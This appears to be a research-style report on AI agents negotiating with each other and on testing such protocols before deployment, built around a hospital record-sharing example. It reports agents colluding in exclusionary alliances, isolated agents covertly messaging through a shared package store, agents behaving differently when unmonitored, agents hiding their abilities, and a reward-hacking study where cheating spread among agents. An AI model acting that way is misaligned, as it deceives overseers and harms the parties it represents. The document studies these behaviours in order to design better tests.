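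Agents may do better with rules than with a whole theory of ethics. In *SCARCE*, published in October, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) watched agents create rules without being asked. Five coding agents each had to rebuild a program from a working copy and its manual. They could run or test code only on one shared machine, and each had a private deadline and a budget of credits. In each round, they stated what position in the queue they wanted, for how long, and what they would pay. They could send private messages before voting on the order. Their instructions were to base their votes mainly on the bids.

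Eight models took part. Three models, one of them also a participant, classified what the agents said. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which some of these behaviours appeared:

| Model | Shortest job first | Nearest deadline first | Returning favours | Forming alliances | Protecting a reputation | Making new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 44 | 3 | 19 | 14 | 30 | 19 |
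| Kimi K3 | 32 | 30 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 18 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 50 | 32 | 21 | 16 | 1 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All eight models used conventions from computer science, mainly letting the shortest job go first. Only the top four, the larger models released since June 2026, regularly built relationships. One agent kept a promise to its own disadvantage, reasoning that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Another proposed settling ties by task number, and an agent in a later round cited this as the established rule.

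GLM-5.3 agents returned favours, formed alliances and appealed to a reputation only when they could remember earlier rounds. Theory predicts this, because an agent can reward or punish past conduct only if it knows about it.

Agents have also invented such conventions outside experiments. Kumar and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. The agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files, and pressed each other to keep commitments.

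It's unclear whether any of this made the coding agents better off. The study didn't compare their norms with a central scheduler, and many alliances later broke down into bidding wars. The norms also partly replaced the auction the designers had specified. Two hospital agents that agreed to take turns getting their way might be cooperating sensibly or colluding against a third.

### Rules that nobody negotiated

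A designer who distrusts what agents will agree on can look for good rules by trial and error. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, did this in a small simulated world. Six agents in two teams gathered wood, stone and gems for building projects, and every ten turns the one that had contributed least was eliminated. A language model repeatedly rewrote the agents' rules, and the search kept the versions that scored best on this formula:

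0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × share of agents surviving − 0.2 × conflict

After 30 rounds of search, the best set had seven rules in order of priority:

1. Deposit any resources the team needs at once.
2. Keep contributing enough to avoid elimination.
3. When carrying nothing, gather what the team needs.
4. Go after whatever the team lacks most.
5. Give any surplus to nearby teammates.
6. Announce a find only if there are at least two resources.
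7. Don't attack unless attacked.

These seven rules scored 0.556 out of a possible 0.6. An instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after reading a description of the game scored 0.332. Agents told to be helpful spent 62% of their actions on messages and gifts, compared with 0.9% for agents under the seven rules, who could predict what their teammates would do without asking.

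The agents all ran on gpt-oss-120b, a model from August 2025 that made no new rules in the coding experiment. A model that can't negotiate good rules may still follow them well, which is an argument for giving simple agents rules that others have found.

But the search needs a score to maximise, and the designers chose it. A search that maximised the plain sum of the hospital agents' utilities would give c = 1, while one that maximised the Nash product would give c = 0.577, so A and B would bargain over the formula instead of the rule. Kumar, Saito and colleagues checked 27 combinations of weights and found that the evolved rules always beat the instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, so their result doesn't depend on the exact weights. This is only limited reassurance, because the two sets of rules differed only in productivity. Both left a third of the agents alive, and neither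 produced any conflict.

The four eliminated agents had no say either. An agent that was bad at gathering might have objected to the rule against attacks, since attacking a rival was one of its few ways to survive. A negotiation would have revealed that objection.

### Which predictions about power and vulnerability hold up

The best support for the power view comes from the coding experiment, where the researchers changed the agents' real resources instead of describing agents as strong. When one GLM-5.3 agent started with 1,500 credits and the other four with 1,000, it won first place in 34% of rounds, compared with an equal share of 20%. But its win rate fell from 45% while it still had most of its budget to 11% once it had spent more than two thirds.

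Impatience also affected bids roughly as Rubinstein's model predicts, at least early on. In the first task, agents near their deadlines bid an average of 101 credits, compared with 46 for agents with more time. In the second, the averages were 131 and 39. By the third task, agents near their deadlines were bidding far less than the others, apparently because they had learned to recognise when they could no longer finish and so would gain nothing from an early place in the queue.

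The prediction that a better fallback brings better terms is still largely untested on recent models. In the house sale, only the wording of the prompts changed. Price limits did vary in the Yale tournament, but its main comparisons are between models, not between strong and weak fallbacks. A fair test would be to give B a separate service actually worth 1 or 1.4 and check whether c moved as predicted.

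The studies' most consistent finding is that capability itself is a source of power. Two agents can be equally patient and face the same risk of breakdown while one is better at bargaining, so an owner can get better terms by paying for a better model. This is a clear instance of the vulnerability view's prediction that weaker parties will do worse for reasons unrelated to the merits of their case.

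Its defenders also hope that agents who meet repeatedly will protect each other, but the evidence is mixed. The four larger recent models made concessions for the sake of others in 3% to 7% of rounds. In one case, an agent that had bid more gave up first place to another that was near its deadline. But three of the four also formed alliances that shut others out, in 2% to 6% of rounds. So protection can arise without anyone designing it, as Vanderschraaf argued, but it isn't guaranteed.

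Groups that mix advanced and cheap agents may be harsher. Kumar, Abebe and colleagues warn that if advanced agents form alliances that cheaper ones can't join, users of the cheaper agents will be at a systematic disadvantage. If A ran on a cheap model, its patients would be safer with a fixed limit on c than with any rule that relied on A to argue for them.

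## How a negotiation protocol can be tested before deployment

A fixed limit on c protects A's patients only if both agents stay within it. The agents' owners can learn a lot about whether they will by running the negotiation many times on invented cases before the agents transfer any real records. The owners have to test the protocol with the models that will use it, because the same rules can produce very different behaviour in different models.

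### What a test should measure

The rate of agreement is the easiest number to collect, but an agent that accepts anything will always reach agreement. A fuller test covers seven things:

- whether each party does better than it would without an agreement
- how far the outcome is from the solution that the parties chose as their target
- how often the outcome breaches the weakest party's floor
- how much the terms change when models swap roles or a new model takes over
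- how much a party gains by misreporting its utilities
- how often talks break down, and whether a deal was possible when they did
- whether the agents keep to the agreement afterwards

An agent can offer each party at least its outside option and still propose a division far from the Nash solution. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) describes a model that proposes how to divide the gains from a negotiation. Every proposal gave each party at least its outside option. Closeness to the Nash solution was 99% on invented problems, but only 89% and 54% on problems from two collections of human negotiations.

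For the hospital agents, closeness could be measured as the Nash product they reach divided by the largest possible product, 0.770. This score barely changes near its maximum, so the owners should also record c. For example, c = 0.5 and c = 0.65 both score 97%, but A gets 0.75 from the first and 0.58 from the second.

Averages can also hide breaches of a floor, so the owners need to count breaches one by one. If half the runs end at c = 0.45 and half at c = 0.7, the average of 0.575 looks almost perfect, yet half the runs break any limit below 0.7.

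### A test plan for the hospital agents

Suppose the owners choose the Nash solution, c = 0.577, as their target and guarantee A a utility of at least 0.6, which limits c to at most 0.632. Each agent's actual utility without a deal is 0, except in the second test.

| Test | Runs | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negotiation | 300 cases with different patients, wording and first proposer | c, each agent's utility, breakdowns, and every c above 0.632 |
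| No deal possible | 100 cases in which B could get 1.4 alone | Any agreement at all |
| Swapped models | The 300 ordinary cases again, with each model now acting for the other hospital | The change in average c |
| Misreporting | The ordinary cases with A claiming a fallback of 0.5, then with B claiming 1 | The liar's true utility, minus what it got when honest |
| Compliance | A simulated month of transfers after each deal, first with two agents and then with many | The share of records passed on without asking, compared with the agreed c |

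In the second test, B needs c to be at least 0.7, but any value above 0.632 would put A below its floor, so both agents should end the negotiation without a deal. An agent that has learned to accept any terms will fail only this test.

The swap separates the effect of the hospitals' interests from that of the models' skill. If c averages 0.52 when one model acts for A and 0.63 when the same model acts for B, the gap of 0.11 comes from the models. The benchmark for misreporting is what each hospital would gain from its lie if a mediator applied the Nash solution within the limit, which is 0.167 for A and 0.110 for B. Much larger gains in the test would suggest a flaw in the protocol.

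Suppose none of the 300 ordinary runs breaches the limit. If the true breach rate were p, the chance of 300 clean runs would be (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that this result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p = 0.00994

After 300 runs without a breach, the true breach rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a service that negotiated 10,000 such agreements a year would have about 100 breaches. The owners would need about 3,000 clean runs to lower the upper limit to 0.1%, and a single breach in the first 300 would raise it from 1% to about 1.6%.

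The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the owners wrote only 30 cases and ran each one ten times, and every repeat of a case ended the same way, they would have only 30 independent results. A clean record would then be consistent with a failure rate as high as 9.5%. For a limit this simple, it is easier to prevent failures than to measure how often they happen. Software can reject any agreement with c above 0.632, and the testers can spend their time looking for ways around the software.

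### Problems with known answers

The most exact tests use problems with known solutions. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes a set of such tests for Agent2Agent, Google's standard for messages between agents. The standard specifies how messages travel but not whether the resulting bargain is efficient or open to manipulation. The paper's framework adds rules for each type of negotiation and a program that checks every message against them before delivering it.

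In one problem, two agents divide two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent values the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent has the opposite values. Giving each agent all of the good it prefers produces the highest total value, 400. Splitting both goods equally produces 300, or 75% of the maximum.

Two models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) and Llama 4 Scout (April 2025), each negotiated 30 times under each condition. With the formal protocol, they always reached agreement. But Llama 3.1 8B captured only 76% of the possible total without the checker, hardly more than an even split would give, and 78% with it. Llama 4 Scout captured about 83% with or without the checker. The checker made Llama 3.1 8B's results noticeably more consistent, which may matter more to a hospital than the two-point gain.

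A second problem was a sealed-bid auction between agents that valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain by misstating its value. With both models, the item always went to the agent that valued it most. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B's was exactly 90 only once and otherwise ranged from 75 to 100. These errors did no harm because the next bidder's value was only 65. A bid of 75 would have lost to a rival that valued the item at 85. A tester who looked only at outcomes would have missed this difference, and so would an owner who replaced one model with the other after the test.

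The same study shows how easily testers can miscount breakdowns. When the smaller model negotiated in free conversation, the first version of the software recorded agreement in 70% of runs. A new set of runs with corrected software gave 90%. Albayaydh and Zhao then read the three remaining failures and found that two were real agreements in which the agent hadn't put the word "ACCEPT" where the software checked for it, so the true rate for those runs was about 97%. Testers should therefore read the transcript of every apparent breakdown.

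In a third problem, three agents had to divide five tasks, and they reached agreement in one of 24 attempts. The cause is uncertain because nobody kept the transcripts, but the result is a reason not to assume that a protocol for two hospitals will still work when a pharmacy joins.

Test problems with known answers are good for ruling agents out. A model that splits everything equally when its partner wants different things is unlikely to find good trades between X-rays and psychiatric notes. Passing these tests is weaker evidence that an agent will bargain well in practice, because nobody can write a real hospital's utility as a formula as simple as 1 − c².

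### Games built from negotiating positions

Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to make the games in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* more like real disputes. They took position papers from an exercise in which people played countries at a climate negotiation, and used a language model to extract what each country most wanted to secure or avoid. In the games, parties make binding commitments one deal at a time and receive their payoffs only at the end.

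The games are too large to solve exactly, so Benac and colleagues compare each result with a no-negotiation baseline, in which every party chooses its commitments alone. They also generated artificial games, some small enough to solve. Their main test concerned how an agent should value a half-finished agreement. They compared three methods:

- The short-sighted method counts only what the commitments made so far are worth.
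- The cautious method assumes that good outcomes will happen anyway, so it looks mainly at the harm a new commitment could do.
- The defensive method assumes that others will carry out any credible threat, so it tries to secure gains early.

No method was best in every setting. In the five climate games, the defensive method raised the parties' total payoff by 27 over the baseline, while the cautious one lowered it by 83. The cautious method did better in large artificial games with opposed parties, mostly harmful goals, and deals that looked good but later led to heavy losses. There it raised the total payoff by 12, while the defensive method lowered it by 197.

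The hospital agents could fall into this kind of trap. A might agree that emergencies need no consent, and later agree to a broad definition of "emergency". Each clause could look harmless when A accepts it, but together they remove most of the protection A wanted. This weakness can show up in a game with binding steps but not in a benchmark with one final offer.

The scoring adds up the parties' payoffs, so it can count a deal as a success even if one party ends up below its baseline. Testers should compare each party's payoff with its baseline. In the version that Benac and colleagues tested, all parties knew each other's preferences, so the results don't show what happens when parties lie about them.

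### Tournaments against rivals

A hospital agent may have to compete for partners as well as bargain with them. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated freight market. Nine negotiating programs, from simple rules to trained policies, acted as both shippers and carriers. After they agreed on prices, a matching procedure gave each shipper at most one carrier, so a carrier could lose an agreed deal to a cheaper rival.

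In some rounds the market was balanced. In others the researchers removed two programs from one side to make that side scarce, and rotated through all 36 possible pairs so that no program benefited from the choice. They compared programs only on days when both were present. These were the results for three of the carriers:

| Carrier | Deals won, balanced market | Deals won, few shippers | Average margin, balanced market | Average margin, few shippers |
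|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained alone | 62% | 16% | $90 | $41 |
| Policy trained against rivals | 92% | 92% | $29 | $36 |
| Simple rules | 93% | 94% | −$46 | −$62 |

The first policy had learned to get good prices from one shipper at a time. Its training included no cases where a shipper agreed and then chose somebody else. When shippers were scarce, it usually got no deal.

Whether this counts as failure depends on the measure, because the policy that won 16% of deals earned slightly more on average than the one that won 92%. A freight company might accept that result, but a hospital that needed a partner every day could not. The program that followed simple rules had the opposite problem, since it nearly always found a partner but lost money.

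The policy trained against rivals did badly as a shipper for another reason. In two of the three market conditions, it earned significantly less than each of the eight other programs. One of its inputs described how its other negotiations were going. During training it had no other negotiations, so this input never changed. In the tournament it had several at once, but the engineers kept the input at its training value so that the policy wouldn't receive unfamiliar data. It therefore couldn't use its alternatives as leverage. In one round that the researchers traced, it opened at about 94% of the most it could pay, and the other side accepted at once. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers haven't yet retrained the policy with the live input to see whether it improves.

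Hospital agents could have the same fault. If A's developer trained it on one negotiation at a time, A might ignore a better offer from a third hospital. The second policy's problem shows that training against rivals isn't enough if the agent sees different information after deployment.

In the tournament, the language model DeepSeek-R1 70B completed only 2.5% of its deals because its answers usually exceeded a 90-second limit on the researchers' single graphics card. It still beat the carrier with simple rules, which lost money on average, because it rarely traded and a missed deal scored 0. The hospitals could reward the same behaviour if they scored a breakdown as 0 and a bad deal as negative. They should report breakdowns separately and note which ones came from slow hardware.

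The prices were synthetic, and the researchers work for a company that develops freight negotiation software, so the dollar figures shouldn't guide purchases. The gap between training and competition is more likely to appear in other settings. In *SidConArena*, Feng, Chen and He (2026) found a milder gap in a trading game, where a model's score against copies of itself was related to its success against other models but didn't determine it. They ran only 20 mixed games, too few for a precise ranking but enough to show why a test plan should include swapping models.

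### Simulated counterparties

If B's owner refuses to take part in tests, A's owner can build a stand-in for B. Reid and colleagues regard this as a fallback, because the result depends on guesses about how another organisation designed its agent. Using copies of A is easier, but they may share A's mistakes and its standard of fairness.

*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) shows how misleading a stand-in can be. Five agents played a regulator and four interested parties who had 15 turns to negotiate a regulation. On each turn an agent could support, oppose, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave, and the regulator would decide any issue left open. Andric used three scenarios and models from four families, and ran each combination 15 times.

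Without structured notes on the negotiation, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement, and switching on the models' reasoning mode made no difference. But about a third of human negotiations end in full consensus under the American rule-making procedure that inspired the scenarios.

Some of the failed simulations looked realistic. In a scenario about emergency electricity cuts, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning followed a different path in each of its 15 runs, and agents softened their positions in 14 of them, but every run ended in deadlock. A tester who checked only for varied and flexible behaviour would have approved this simulator.

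A small change to the software reversed the result. When each agent kept private notes on the concessions made and the issues still open, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement. Giving an agent a ready-made summary didn't help, so the agents apparently had to write the notes themselves. A's owner might forecast that talks with B would nearly always fail or usually succeed, depending on this design choice.

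Andric recommends rejecting a simulator if nearly all its runs end the same way, whether in agreement or in deadlock. Rejection takes few runs, since 15 deadlocks in 15 runs imply a true deadlock rate of at least 80%, at 95% confidence. Approval takes far more, because by the same method 15 runs without a breach are still consistent with a breach rate of up to 20%.

Simple scripted negotiators, which conceded more as the deadline approached, reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. Andric cites this result against the possible objection that the agents were right to hold out because they lost nothing by refusing and the regulator would decide anyway. The result shows that agreement was possible, but the scenarios had no numerical payoffs, so it doesn't show that agreement was in the agents' interest.

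The study also compares models with people, while the hospital agents will negotiate with other AI agents. If B runs on one of the tested models without notes, a simulated deadlock could accurately predict a real one. A stand-in therefore needs the same model, instructions and memory as the real counterparty. Even a stand-in that forecasts B badly can expose weaknesses in A, such as accepting a deal worth less than its fallback.

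### Joint tests in a shared environment

The direct remedy is for the owners to test their real agents together. No organisation can inspect the others' agents or run the whole system by itself, so such tests are lacking, which Reid and colleagues call a "joint evaluation gap". They recommend that agreements between organisations require joint tests, and that the shared platform provide a closed environment similar to the real one, with results available to all participants.

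Testing agents together can find failures that neither owner would notice alone. One agent might interpret "authorised" as permission from the patient, while the other interprets it as permission from a doctor. Each agent would pass its own tests, and the clash would appear only when they exchanged records. Testers can also give one agent corrupted instructions and see whether the problem spreads to the others.

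Both owners may hesitate to take part. If B's owner sees 300 negotiations, it can estimate the worst terms A will accept and use that knowledge later. The platform could reduce this risk by assigning invented fallbacks for the test and letting an independent operator keep the full logs. But invented fallbacks would make the test less like the real negotiation, and so somewhat less accurate.

Reid and colleagues also distinguish what an agent can do (its capability) from what it tends to do under real conditions (its propensity). Testing an agent together with its real counterparties gives some evidence about propensity. On the open internet, where an agent may meet anyone, that evidence soon goes out of date, so the owner has to rely more on limiting the worst the agent could do.

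An agent may also behave well only because it thinks someone is watching. Testers can check for this by running the same case several times, changing only the sentence that tells the agent whether it is under evaluation, in real use or unmonitored. If B keeps to the cap only when the prompt mentions monitoring, its compliance in other tests is weak evidence that it will comply when unmonitored.

### Compliance has to be tested in groups

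An agent that keeps an agreement when alone may break it after seeing others do so. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so a correct program could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as hard-coding the answer the faulty test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

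Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. These results come from several of them:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it (nearly always rejecting it) | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
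| An accepted cheat, with the same warning | 82% |

Testing agents individually would have revealed a modest problem but missed most of the danger. Catching the cheat wasn't enough either, since a third of the agents that saw it after the reviewer's verdict still cheated, having learned from it how to pass. Warnings worked much better when they came before the system had accepted the cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread. Agents' behaviour also depends on the model they run on. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in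 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

These were all programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The pressure to cheat was unusually strong because honest work could never pass. A hospital agent can do much of its job while respecting a cap on transfers, so it may have less reason to copy a violation. But B still gains from every extra record, and a shared log would show it how others had got away with sending more.

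Suppose 50 hospitals join the service and their agents share a log of transfers. The owners could plant one agent that exceeds its cap and count how many others then exceed theirs. They should repeat the test with the log marking the transfers over the cap as accepted, then with the log marking them as violations, and then with an honest agent posting a warning. Vaid's results suggest the log should mark a transfer as accepted only after software has checked it against the cap. They also give a reason to try removing violations from the log, which Vaid didn't test.

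Group tests need many separate groups, because agents that influence one another are not independent. Seeing no cheating among 300 agents in a single network does not support the 1% figure from the test plan. If the owners ran 12 separate networks and saw no outbreak of cheating, the true rate could still be as high as 22% of networks.

### What no test can rule out

These figures apply only to the models, prompts and cases in the test. If B's owner installs a new model, the old results may no longer hold, as the two models in the auction showed. The hospitals' agreement could require a new test whenever a model changes, but the hospitals would still have trouble noticing an update that a model's provider made without telling them.

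B's alternatives can change as well. Testers can include the changes they foresee, but the cases that cause trouble in practice are often ones nobody thought to test. A sufficiently capable agent may also hide its abilities if it expects the test result to restrict it.

The owners can measure how close the agents come to 0.577 and how often A falls below 0.6, but they cannot test whether the Nash solution was the right target or whether 0.6 is enough for patients who never took part in the negotiation.

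The hospitals can limit some of the remaining risk by starting small. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations might assess an agent more like an apprentice, by gathering evidence as it works, although an AI system can't be held answerable as an apprentice can. The hospitals could begin with a cap of 0.1 on records that are easy to replace, audit every transfer, and raise the cap as breach-free agreements accumulate. After 3,000 independent agreements without a breach, they could rule out breach rates above about 0.1%, but they would have to restart the count if either side changed its model.
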